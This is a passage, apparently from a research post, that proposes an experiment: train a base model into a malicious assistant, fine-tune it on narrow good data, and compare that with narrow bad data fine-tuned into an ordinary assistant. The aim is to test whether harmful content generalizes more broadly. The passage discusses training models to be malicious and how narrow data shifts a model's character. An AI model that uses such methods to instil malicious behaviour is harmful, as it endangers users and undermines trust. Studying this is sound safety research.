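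A fairer reversal would start from a base model and train it into a malicious assistant with as much varied data as developers use to make a decent one. Fine-tuning it on narrow good data would then be comparable to fine-tuning an ordinary assistant on narrow bad data. If the two had equally broad effects at equal excess loss, surprise relative to the starting model would explain the usual gap between bad and good data well. If bad data still generalized more broadly in the ordinary assistant than good data did in the malicious one, harmful content itself would account for some of the gap. Good data might also generalize more broadly, perhaps because general training had already made decent characters easier to recover.
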